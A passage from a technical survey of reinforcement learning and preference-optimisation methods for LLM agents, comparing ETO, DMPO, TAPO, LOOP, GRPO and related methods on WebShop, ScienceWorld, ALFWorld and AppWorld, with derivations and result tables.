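| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| + imaginary success | 29.56 | 83.85 |
| + uneven clipping | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| + all-failure groups | 31.28 | 86.09 |

The all-failure groups accounted for about a quarter of the total gain on AIME and a third on AMC, another mathematics competition. Most of the gain came from changing the balance of rewards and penalties in mixed groups.

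Xu and colleagues make the opposite choice. They multiply every penalty by the fraction of the group that passed the checks, so a group of eight failures adds no penalty. They argue that such a group shows the model what to avoid but not where the probability should go instead. In their tests, this worked better than applying the same penalties to every group. The two results are compatible because Nan and colleagues also reward successes in other groups, which gives the model something to move towards, while Xu and colleagues train on penalties alone. Neither team tested the other's method.

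## WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld: learning from pairs of successful and failed attempts

DPO needs pairs of outputs, which an agent environment does not supply. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) created them by pairing a model's own failed attempts with an expert's successes. They tested their method, Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. ETO's scores are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers reused its tasks, test sets and way of making pairs.

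### Pairing a model's failures with an expert's successes

ETO works in a loop:

1. Fine-tune the model on expert trajectories. For WebShop these came from human shoppers and from GPT-4 purchases that scored above 0.7. For ScienceWorld a search program produced them.
2. Let the fine-tuned model attempt every training task once.
3. Compare each attempt with the expert's. The one with the higher reward becomes the preferred trajectory and the other the rejected one. If both succeeded, discard the pair.
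4. Train with DPO, treating each whole trajectory as one output but counting only the tokens that the model wrote.
5. Go back to step 2, with the new model as the reference policy.

Expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. The last two also have "unseen" test tasks, which vary the training tasks in important ways. An agent that has learned to boil water might have to boil lead, for example. The average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

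| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.530 | 0.600 | 0.672 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 | 0.629 | 0.664 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 | 0.221 | 0.291 |
| ETO | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.724 |

Rejection sampling here means adding the model's own successes to the expert data and imitating both. ETO did better than this on every test set, with the widest margin on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. In WebShop, the share of perfect purchases rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, or nine more out of 200. Song and colleagues give an example in which the supervised agent buys a hair treatment without choosing the "3pc" option and scores 0.5, while the ETO agent chooses it and scores 1.

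PPO did badly, especially on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues blame PPO's instability and ALFWorld's rewarding only complete success. They give few details of how they set PPO up, so the result may reflect their implementation as much as the method.

The loop improved the agent for only two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld, where two further rounds left the agent worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

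ETO also depended on expert demonstrations. When Song and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and paired the untuned model's own better and worse WebShop attempts, the average reward fell from 0.179 to 0.125. Rejection sampling from the same starting point raised it to 0.484, and ETO after rejection sampling reached 0.512. This is consistent with DPO's loss, which only requires the gap in likelihood between two attempts to grow. If both attempts are poor, the gap can grow without the model learning to do the task.

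### Why the normalising constant no longer cancels

In DPO's derivation, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because both outputs share the prompt $x$. If the same formula is applied to each turn of a trajectory, the term becomes $\beta \log Z(s)$, which depends on the state $s$. When two attempts pass through different pages, these terms differ and do not cancel when one attempt's total is subtracted from the other's.

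Song and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the whole trajectory as a single output, so that $Z$ depends only on the instruction. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that this uses a formula meant for single-step tasks. Their alternative, DMPO, changes the derivation in two places.

The first change concerns what training holds close to the reference policy. In DPO it is the probability of each action in a given state. In DMPO it is the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of its time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

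$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} P_{T-1}}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at turn $t$, counting from zero. The ideal occupancy measure is then $d_{\text{ref}}(s,a) \exp(r(s,a)/\beta) / Z$. Because $d$ is one distribution over all pairs of states and actions, $Z$ does not depend on the state. Shi and colleagues also give a practical reason for the change. An agent that imitates an expert may make a small mistake, land in a state the expert never visited, and make worse mistakes there. A constraint on occupancy favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

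The second change deals with length. When DMPO adds up the discounted rewards of a trajectory with $T$ turns, it also adds up $T$ discounted copies of $\beta \log Z$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ these amount to 4.1 copies for a five-turn attempt and 7.9 for a fifteen-turn attempt, so they do not cancel. DMPO therefore multiplies each trajectory's total by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^T)$, which leaves exactly one copy on each side. The environment's own probabilities cancel too, and the loss becomes

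$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w)\, h_t^w - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l)\, h_t^l \right) \right], \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $h_t = \log \big( \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t) \big)$ for turn $t$, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected trajectories. The only practical difference from DPO on whole trajectories is the weight $\phi$. For a five-turn purchase the weights are:

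| Turn | DPO | DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Click the product | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Select size | 1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Select colour | 1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Buy | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Early turns get more weight because the chance of reaching a late state includes the probability of every action that led there. This suits an attempt that went wrong at the search, but not one in which the agent did everything right except click the "buy" button, because the decisive turn then has the smallest weight. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns on which the reference policy was less confident, rather than weighting turns by position.

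Longer trajectories get more total weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights add up to 2.8 for five turns and 6.1 for fifteen. The difference is much smaller with $\gamma = 0.5$, where the totals are 1.8 and 2.0. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains models to hold conversations with users and call tools. In its data, the rejected dialogue was always shorter for some tasks and always longer for others. To remove the resulting bias, it divides each weight by the sum of the weights for that trajectory.

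### How exact is the derivation?

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the sum of rewards, and introduces the length factor without proof. Their method compares stretches of dialogue with equal numbers of turns, so the constants cancel without a length factor.

Shi and colleagues concede a more basic limit, that no loss can optimise the objective exactly in multi-turn dynamic environments in general, and call DMPO "a good approximation". A language agent's state contains its whole history, so the agent cannot reach a late state more often without also taking the earlier actions more often. But if only the last click earns a reward, the formula for the ideal occupancy measure raises the frequency of that click and not of the clicks that lead to it, which no policy can do.

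There is an exact derivation for environments that always give the same reply to the same history. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, keep DPO's original constraint on action probabilities but work backwards from the last turn. Let $V(s)$ be the best expected final reward from state $s$, less the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. It equals $\beta \log Z(s)$, so it is the troublesome constant under another name. Under the ideal policy, the final reward $u$ of a trajectory is

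$$u = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t \;+\; V(s_0) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big( V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] \big)$$

The expectation is over the replies that the environment might have given to the previous action. $V(s_0)$ cancels because it is the same for both attempts. The last sum measures luck in the environment's replies. Suppose a search returns a page with value 0.9 half the time and a page with value 0.3 otherwise. The expected value is 0.6, so the search adds 0.3 to an attempt's sum when it returns the first page and subtracts 0.3 when it returns the second. If the environment always gives the same reply to the same action, every term in this sum is zero.

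This leaves plain DPO with the log-ratios summed over turns, which is the loss that Song and colleagues had used. ETO's loss therefore needs neither of DMPO's changes in a deterministic environment. The constants do not cancel in Shi and colleagues' account because it applies the single-turn formula to each turn separately, without carrying the value of one state into the next. In a random environment, the loss is biased because it attributes the effects of chance to the model's actions. Correcting this bias would require a network that estimates $V$, and Xiong and colleagues note that this makes the distinction between DPO and conventional reinforcement learning less clear.

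They tested the loss on mathematics problems that a model solves over up to six turns with a Python interpreter, whose output depends only on the code. For each problem they sampled 30 attempts and paired a random correct one with a random wrong one, and they repeated this for three rounds. Accuracy on MATH with Gemma-1.1-7B was:

| Training | MATH |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 47.3 |
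| DPO, interpreter's output included in the loss | 48.9 |
| DPO, interpreter's output masked | 51.2 |
| The same, with the original model as reference in every round | 48.0 |

The first four rows had the same order on the three other models tested. Here, learning from failures beat discarding them, but most of the advantage depended on masking text the model had not written and updating the reference policy after each round.

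*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same masked loss for games such as Wordle and twenty questions. It adds a supervised term on the preferred trajectory to guard against likelihood displacement. In twenty questions, another language model gives the answers, which may vary between attempts, so the exact derivation may not hold there.

### DMPO against ETO

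Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same tasks as Song and colleagues, again with expert trajectories as the preferred half of each pair. In what they call the clean setting, they removed rejected attempts that contained repeated actions or meaningless text:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 | Shi and colleagues |
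| Rejection sampling | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 | Song and colleagues |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 | Song and colleagues |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 | Shi and colleagues |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 | Shi and colleagues |

DMPO has the best score in each column, but its lead over ETO is under 0.01 on WebShop and on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Only its 0.039 lead on seen ScienceWorld tasks is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

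On those seen tasks, rejection sampling also beat ETO, by 0.716 to 0.685. The two started from different supervised models, so this may not mean that discarding failures works better than pairing them with successes. ETO started from Shi and colleagues' model, which scored 0.568, and rejection sampling started from one that scored 0.674. ETO therefore added 0.117, and rejection sampling added 0.042. When Song and colleagues ran both from the same model, ETO scored 0.738, higher than both rejection sampling at 0.716 and DMPO.

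The PPO row is also copied from Song and colleagues, so PPO's poor result in the second paper is not a replication.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with both losses on SOTOPIA, a social benchmark in which two agents with private goals negotiate or cooperate in conversation. The other speaker's replies are unpredictable, so the theoretical case for plain DPO is weakest here. ETO, which uses plain DPO, nevertheless averaged 5.45 on the benchmark's combined measure of goals and relationships, compared with 5.43 for DMPO. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still applies DMPO to command-line tasks, using pairs of higher- and lower-scoring attempts in the same environment.

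### Noisy and long rejected attempts

Shi and colleagues also trained on the attempts they had filtered out, in which the model repeated actions or produced meaningless words. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
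| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher than plain DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by small amounts. DPO scores higher on the seen ALFWorld tasks with both models. Its lead there with Llama-2, 0.474 against 0.433, is the largest gap in the table and amounts to about six more of the 140 test tasks completed.

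The choice of rejected attempts mattered more than the choice of loss. On seen ScienceWorld tasks, Llama-2 with DMPO scored 0.619 with noisy rejected attempts and 0.724 with clean ones, while switching from DPO to DMPO on the noisy data gained only 0.018. A likely explanation is that DPO's formula gives a pair less weight as the margin between its two attempts grows. A trajectory full of repeated actions is easy to distinguish from an expert's without any knowledge of the task, so the margin grows quickly, before the model has learned which actions were wrong. If the rejected attempt is instead fluent but buys the wrong product, the two attempts differ mainly in the actions that matter.

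To study length, Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy attempts into three groups by maximum length and trained Mistral-7B on equal numbers of pairs from each. As the rejected attempts got longer, ScienceWorld scores fell rapidly with DPO but did not with DMPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to DMPO's length factor. The discount probably helps too, because the meaningless repetition tends to come late, where DMPO's weights are small. On WebShop, the best $\gamma$ was smaller with noisy rejected attempts than with clean ones. The length experiment cannot separate length from quality, since a longer noisy attempt also contains more noise.

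### Using failures without pairing them

Pairing attempts wastes data when a task yields, say, one success and seven failures. *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents* (Zhou, Li and Zeng, 2026) uses groups of attempts instead. Its method, TAPO, samples several attempts at each task from the supervised model and computes each attempt's advantage relative to its group, as GRPO does. The reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. TAPO keeps PPO's clipping and discards groups with no successes.

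TAPO adds two things to GRPO. It updates only on tokens where the model's entropy is at least 0.01 nats, which excludes roughly half of all tokens, those the model was most certain about. It also adds a supervised loss on the successful attempts, with a quarter of the weight of the main loss.

Zhou and colleagues report an average of 0.894 over the five test sets for Qwen3-4B with TAPO, against 0.694 for ETO. The ETO figure is the original one for Llama-2-7B, so the comparison mixes a change of method with two years of progress in models. Qwen3-4B scored higher than ETO on all five test sets after supervised fine-tuning alone. The results that share a base model are more informative:

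| Training of Qwen3-4B | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.687 | 0.817 | 0.695 | 0.782 | 0.728 |
| DPO | 0.743 | 0.824 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.922 | 0.838 |
| Fixed advantages of +1 and −1 | 0.784 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| TAPO | 0.819 | 0.902 | 0.845 | 0.956 | 0.946 |

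With this model, rejection sampling, which discards failures, beats DPO, which pairs them with successes, in every column. Song and colleagues had found the opposite with ETO. TAPO, which uses failures without pairing them, did better than rejection sampling on everything except WebShop, where the two were level. Its largest gain over rejection sampling was 0.108, on the unseen household tasks.

TAPO's scores are somewhat flattering because they combine results from different stopping points. The WebShop and ScienceWorld scores match those after three passes over the data, while the ALFWorld score matches the one after five. After three passes, the score on unseen ALFWorld tasks was 0.916 instead of 0.946.

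Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, averaging the results over WebShop and the two unseen test sets. The full method scored 0.870, and imitating successes alone scored 0.817. When they let TAPO update every token, the score was 0.836, so without the entropy filter, learning from failures added only 0.019 to the score from imitation alone. The filter may help by not penalising routine text in failed attempts, but it also changes the size of the updates. The loss is an average over the selected tokens, so leaving out half the tokens roughly doubles the weight of each remaining one relative to the supervised term.

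## AppWorld: preference and policy-gradient methods in one experiment

Many of the comparisons on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld used scores copied from earlier papers or changed the base model along with the method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training one model on AppWorld with versions of DPO, PPO and GRPO, and with methods that discard failed attempts. They also introduced a method called LOOP, which did best.

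### The tasks

An AppWorld agent writes Python code that can call any of 457 functions across nine simulated apps, and reads the result before writing more. One task is to "like" every payment made today that involves the user's roommates. The agent has to log in to the payment app, find out who the roommates are and filter the payments. Early in training, the model tended to treat the user's friends on the payment app as roommates. Later it looked the roommates up in the phone's contacts.

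When the agent finishes, a set of unit tests checks that it made the requested changes and no others. The training reward is the share of these tests that pass. In one failed attempt, the agent was asked to download the liked songs in the user's library but also downloaded liked songs from outside it. It passed four of the six tests, for a reward of 0.67. The published scores count a task only if every test passes.

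Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones. They used 72 training tasks, three variants of each of 24 scenarios, and left out the hardest level. In each round, the model made six attempts at each of 40 tasks, with up to 40 turns per attempt. The "normal" test has 168 tasks. The "challenge" test has 417 tasks, which require more complex sequences of steps and involve apps that the training tasks do not use.

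### How LOOP works

LOOP stands for leave-one-out proximal policy optimization. It is PPO with the leave-one-out baseline in place of the critic. With $K$ attempts at a task, the advantage of attempt $k$ is

$$\hat{A}_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq k} r_i = \frac{K}{K-1} \left( r_k - \bar{r} \right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average over the whole group. Every token that the model wrote in the attempt gets this advantage. PPO's clipping then applies to each token separately, so the trainer can make several updates on the same batch. The training command in the code for Apple's *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* splits each round's 240 attempts into groups of 32, which gives about seven updates per round.

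Two of the methods that Chen and colleagues compared with LOOP are closely related to it. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the same advantage as LOOP but makes only one update per batch. GRPO, as they ran it, also makes one update per batch, but divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. They tested GRPO with and without a KL penalty, which LOOP does not use.

### Results

The first two score columns below give results for the best checkpoint of each method's best training run, averaged over five evaluations. For the methods in the lower part of the table, Chen and colleagues also reported averages over three separate training runs.

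| Training | Normal | Challenge | Normal, three runs | Challenge, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 21.0 | – | – |
| Rejection sampling | 47.9 | 26.4 | – | – |
| Expert iteration | 58.3 | 32.8 | – | – |
| DPO with tree search | 57.0 | 31.8 | – | – |
| DMPO | 59.0 | 36.3 | – | – |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8 | 26.4 | – | – |
| RLOO | 57.2 | 36.7 | 56.3 | 31.9 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 | 58.0 | 38.1 |
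| GRPO without KL | 59.0 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 | 66.4 | 41.7 |
| LOOP, divided by standard deviation | 61.9 | 39.8 | 59.6 | 35.0 |
| LOOP, one ratio per turn | 64.1 | 40.8 | 61.7 | 38.0 |
| LOOP, one ratio per trajectory | 53.3 | 27.7 | 48.9 | 27.3 |

OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model from 2024, scored 61.9 and 36.7 without any training on AppWorld.

### What learning from failures added

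Expert iteration is rejection sampling in many small rounds, each training only on fresh attempts that pass all of a task's tests. It scored 58.3 on the normal test set, level with DMPO and GRPO. So on tasks similar to the training tasks, those two methods got no measurable benefit from failed attempts. On the challenge test set, expert iteration was 3.5 points behind DMPO and 6.7 behind GRPO. Chen and colleagues also found that it overfit the training tasks more than the reinforcement learning methods did.

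These results don't establish that penalties help an agent cope with unfamiliar apps, because expert iteration differs from GRPO and LOOP in more than its lack of penalties. It also discards an attempt that passes nine tests out of ten, whereas GRPO and LOOP reinforce that attempt if the rest of its group did worse. The DPO result also counts against a benefit from penalties, since DPO with tree search learns from worse actions as well as better ones, yet it scored slightly below expert iteration on both test sets.

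The two DPO methods built their pairs differently. For DMPO, Chen and colleagues sampled two attempts at each task from the current model and kept the pair if the rewards differed by more than a threshold. They updated the reference policy after every round. The original DMPO experiments instead paired an expert's successes with a fixed set of failures. The tree search tried two actions from the same point in an attempt and estimated which led to higher rewards. Both actions in a pair therefore started from the same state, as DPO's derivation assumes. However, the pairs were stored permanently and went out of date as the model changed. DMPO's 4.5-point lead on the challenge test could come from its fresher data, its different loss or its use of whole attempts.

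The methods that ignore failures did better with fresh data. Ordinary rejection sampling, which trained on 1,613 successes collected in advance from the untrained model, scored 47.9 on the normal test, about ten points below expert iteration. Training on AppWorld's own reference solutions scored only 6.2. Some of these solutions rely on facts that an agent could learn only by looking them up, such as the contents of a text message, and the model memorised those facts.

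After LOOP training, the agent gave up on a failed function call about a third as often as before. It also used the word "dummy", usually a sign of an invented password or other value, about a sixth as often. The reward has no term for either habit. The use of "assume" and related words fell about thirtyfold on the validation tasks, from 0.68 to 0.024 per attempt. This change was less consistent, because on the training tasks the rate fell only from 1.94 to 1.54.

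### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing LOOP's advantages by the group's standard deviation lowered its score by 9.4 points on the normal test and 5.9 on the challenge test. Averaged over three training runs, the drops were 6.8 and 6.7 points. Scores varied by about four or five points between runs, so the division probably does lower the score, but by an uncertain amount.

The attempt that downloaded too many songs shows what the division does when rewards include partial credit. Suppose the other five attempts in its group pass every test, and compare it with an attempt that passes none:

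| Failed attempt | Reward | LOOP's advantage | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads too many songs | 0.67 | −0.33 | −2.24 |
| Passes no tests | 0 | −1.00 | −2.24 |

LOOP penalises the near miss a third as much as the complete failure. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, because a group whose rewards are close together has a small standard deviation. Chen and colleagues similarly explain the lower score by saying that the division gives the most weight to tasks where the model nearly always gets the same result, even though it would learn more from tasks it can sometimes solve.

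The same division may account for much of GRPO's gap to LOOP, but the two also differ in the number of updates per batch. The extra updates do not seem to help on their own, since LOOP with the division also makes them, and over three runs it did no better than GRPO without KL on the normal test (59.6 against 60.2) and worse on the challenge test (35.0 against 39.3). Several updates per batch may help only when the advantages are not divided. The comparison lacks LOOP with a single update per batch, which would test this. RLOO is close, but it adds up the tokens of an attempt instead of averaging them, which gives long attempts more weight.

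### Why one ratio per token worked best

LOOP's score also depended on how it calculated the importance ratio. With one ratio per trajectory, small changes in token probability multiply over even more tokens than in a single turn. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens in a failed attempt and each becomes 0.01% less probable, the ratio falls to about 0.61. That is below the clipping limit of 0.8, so the penalty stops for the whole attempt, including any tokens whose probability has hardly changed.

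Increases in a failed attempt's probability are more dangerous than decreases, because clipping sets no upper limit on penalties. If updates on other attempts make each of the 5,000 tokens 0.1% more probable, the ratio for the whole attempt is about 148, and the penalty is multiplied by the same amount. Chen and colleagues capped the overall size of each update, but an attempt like this would still dominate it. With a separate ratio for each token, each token's penalty would grow by only 0.1%.

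Consistent with this, training with one ratio per trajectory or per turn was unstable in the experiments, and clipping often blocked the updates. With one ratio per trajectory, runs diverged before their scores peaked, and the average over three runs was 48.9 on the normal test, lower than expert iteration. One ratio per turn averaged 61.7, and one per token averaged 66.4. Token ratios had almost no advantage over turn ratios on a stricter measure, the share of challenge scenarios in which the agent completed all three variants. In the best runs, this share was 26.6% with one ratio per token and 26.5% with one per turn.

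### Was the comparison fair to PPO?

PPO's 50.8 is the weakest result among the main reinforcement learning methods, but Chen and colleagues admit that it needed more tuning than they gave it. To save memory, they attached a small critic to the policy's last hidden vector instead of training a separate critic network, and they did not let the critic's errors change the policy's weights. The critic therefore had to predict rewards from a representation not trained for that purpose.

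The critic's mean squared error mostly stayed above 0.01 on rewards between 0 and 1, so its predictions were typically off by at least 0.1, which can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose attempts at a task usually earn 0.6 and one earns 0.7. If the critic predicts 0.75, PPO penalises an attempt that was better than usual. Chen and colleagues also found that training quickly diverged when $\lambda$ was 0.95, 0.99 or 0.999, so they set it to 1. With that setting, PPO's advantage differs from LOOP's only in the baseline.

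PPO otherwise kept LOOP's basic settings. Li and colleagues found that PPO is very sensitive to the learning rate and that the critic needs a higher one than the policy. They also found that PPO learns better from a wide variety of tasks in each batch, while GRPO benefits from more attempts at each task. Settings chosen for LOOP may therefore have put PPO at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that this small critic is a worse baseline than the average of five other attempts. It is much weaker evidence about PPO with a full-size, well-tuned critic, and PPO has beaten GRPO in other environments.

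Shared settings could also have affected the other comparisons. For example, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages, but both versions of LOOP used the same learning rate. Every method also started from the same base model and trained on closely related tasks, so the ranking could change with a different model.

### The same methods on other models

Two comparisons from 2026 show that the ranking does change. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on AppWorld with PPO, RLOO, GRPO and their own method, G2PO. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, trained both Qwen2.5-14B and the newer Qwen3-14B. The percentages of tasks completed were:

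| Base model | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | The team's own method | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.8 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 71.3 (LOOP) | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.6 (G2PO) | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.8 | – | 35.5 | 50.9 (SeeUPO) | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.1 | – | 40.4 | 63.6 (SeeUPO) | Hu and colleagues |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the teams used different turn limits and training budgets. PPO came last in Wang and colleagues' experiment even though its critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's, so a badly chosen critic learning rate cannot fully explain PPO's weak results on AppWorld. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat GRPO by about five points with one model and lost by about five with the other. Their percentages match four attempts at each of 57 tasks, so each gap is 12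 attempts out of 228. GRPO's performance collapsed during training on Qwen2.5-14B, which may explain why it lost to PPO with that model.

#### Two ways to share out the blame

Both new methods try to avoid penalising every step of a failed attempt equally. G2PO treats identical observations in different attempts as the same state. It estimates a state's value from the average result of the attempts that passed through it, and gives an action more credit if it led to a more valuable state. G2PO raised success by up to 22 points over GRPO in ALFWorld, but by less than three in AppWorld. AppWorld attempts rarely produce the same output, so each state contains about two observations on average, compared with about five in WebShop and ALFWorld.

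SeeUPO updates the last turn first and then works backwards. Before updating each earlier turn, it multiplies the attempt's advantage by the importance ratios of the turns it has already updated. Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 and the first update cuts the probability of its last turn to 0.8 of the original. SeeUPO then uses an advantage of −0.8 for the preceding turn. It therefore penalises earlier turns less when the updates to later turns have already made the failure less likely. On Qwen3-14B, updating the turns backwards scored 63.6, forwards 56.1, and in random order 33.3.

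#### Normalisation again

Hu and colleagues also tested normalisation, and their result seems to contradict the LOOP experiment. On AppWorld, SeeUPO scored 39.9 with raw advantages, 62.4 with advantages divided by each group's standard deviation, and 63.6 with advantages divided by the whole batch's standard deviation.

Dividing all advantages in a batch by the same number does not change the relative weights of tasks. The gain over raw advantages must therefore come from the overall size of the advantages, either from one batch to the next or relative to the KL penalty. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation does change the weights, and Chen and colleagues blamed that change for LOOP's lower score. Here, dividing by the group's standard deviation made little difference. The two experiments used different models, algorithms and learning rates, so neither supports a general rule about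 dividing by the standard deviation.

### GRPO with larger groups

Pu, Li and colleagues (*Explore More, Drift Less*, 2026) reached much higher scores without a new algorithm. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, with no demonstrations, partial credit or step-level rewards. In February 2026 the agent topped AppWorld's public leaderboard with 86.9 on the normal test set and 67.6 on the challenge test set.

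The leaderboard scores come from one attempt per task with up to 100 turns, whereas training allowed 50. Averaged over four attempts per task, the scores were 83.2 and 66.1 with a 100-turn limit, and 79.5 and 54.6 with a 50-turn limit. The untrained model completed only 22.8% of the normal tasks within 50 turns. For comparison, *Group Verification-Based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai et al., 2026) reports a 3.7% improvement over the best earlier 32-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning.

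The most important change was to make 32 attempts at each task, so that fewer groups consist entirely of failures. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight are mixed, meaning they contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Larger groups also rely less on a single lucky attempt. At the same success rate, about 83% of mixed groups of eight contain exactly one success, compared with about 40% of mixed groups of 32.

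Pu and colleagues then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time. The scores are for the normal test with up to 50 turns, and the entropy figures are for the end of training:

| Version | Score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5 | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for tests passed | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | 0.093 |
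| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| Eight attempts per task | 63.1 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | 0.036 |

Each version had only one training run, and the two largest drops in performance have more than one possible cause. The version with eight attempts per task was trained on a quarter as much data in total. The version with two updates per batch made twice as many updates, each on half as many attempts. Clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of the tokens in this second version, so clipping did not cause the drop by blocking updates.

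#### Why the two recipes disagree

Several of these findings conflict with those of Chen and colleagues:

| | LOOP | Pu and colleagues' GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 32 |
| Training tasks | 72, hardest left out | 90, hardest included |
| Reward | Share of tests passed | All or nothing |
| Divided by standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Updates per batch | About 7 | 1 |
| KL penalty | No | Yes, small |
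| Normal / challenge score | 71.3 / 45.7 | 79.5 / 54.6 |

The base models differ too, so the scores in the last row do not show which recipe is better. The all-or-nothing reward might explain why dividing by the standard deviation did no obvious harm, since every failure scores 0, with no near misses to penalise too heavily. But Pu and colleagues' version with partial credit also divided by it and scored only 1.8 points lower. They did not test their recipe without the division.

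The KL penalty may matter more in longer training. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, runs with and without it were nearly identical for the first half of training. After about 70 of the 90 steps, the outputs of the model without the penalty became much less varied and its validation score stopped improving. Chen and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run, so a late decline would affect their results less.

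The disagreement over hard tasks is more puzzling. Chen and colleagues found that including the hardest tasks did not help and could hurt. Pu and colleagues attribute this to small groups in which every attempt fails. But LOOP's reward gives partial credit, so it can learn from such a group as long as some attempts pass more tests than others. Training on these groups may hurt because the failed attempt that passes the most tests gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

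#### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Training runs thousands of attempts on shared servers, and some end because a server crashes. If the trainer records the crash as a failure, it penalises an attempt that may have been going well. In a group of 32 with 31 successes and one crash, the crashed attempt would get an advantage of about −5.6. Pu and colleagues therefore remove attempts that end in a server fault before calculating the group's average. They still count an attempt as a failure if the agent's own code causes the crash, for example by running out of memory.

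Before Pu and colleagues made the servers reliable and added this rule, similar training runs levelled off at a score of about 47. Comparable recipes reached 73 or 74 afterwards. They cannot tell how much of the improvement came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer attempts. The improvement is larger than most differences between algorithms on AppWorld, so a gap between two teams' scores may be due to their servers as much as their training methods.

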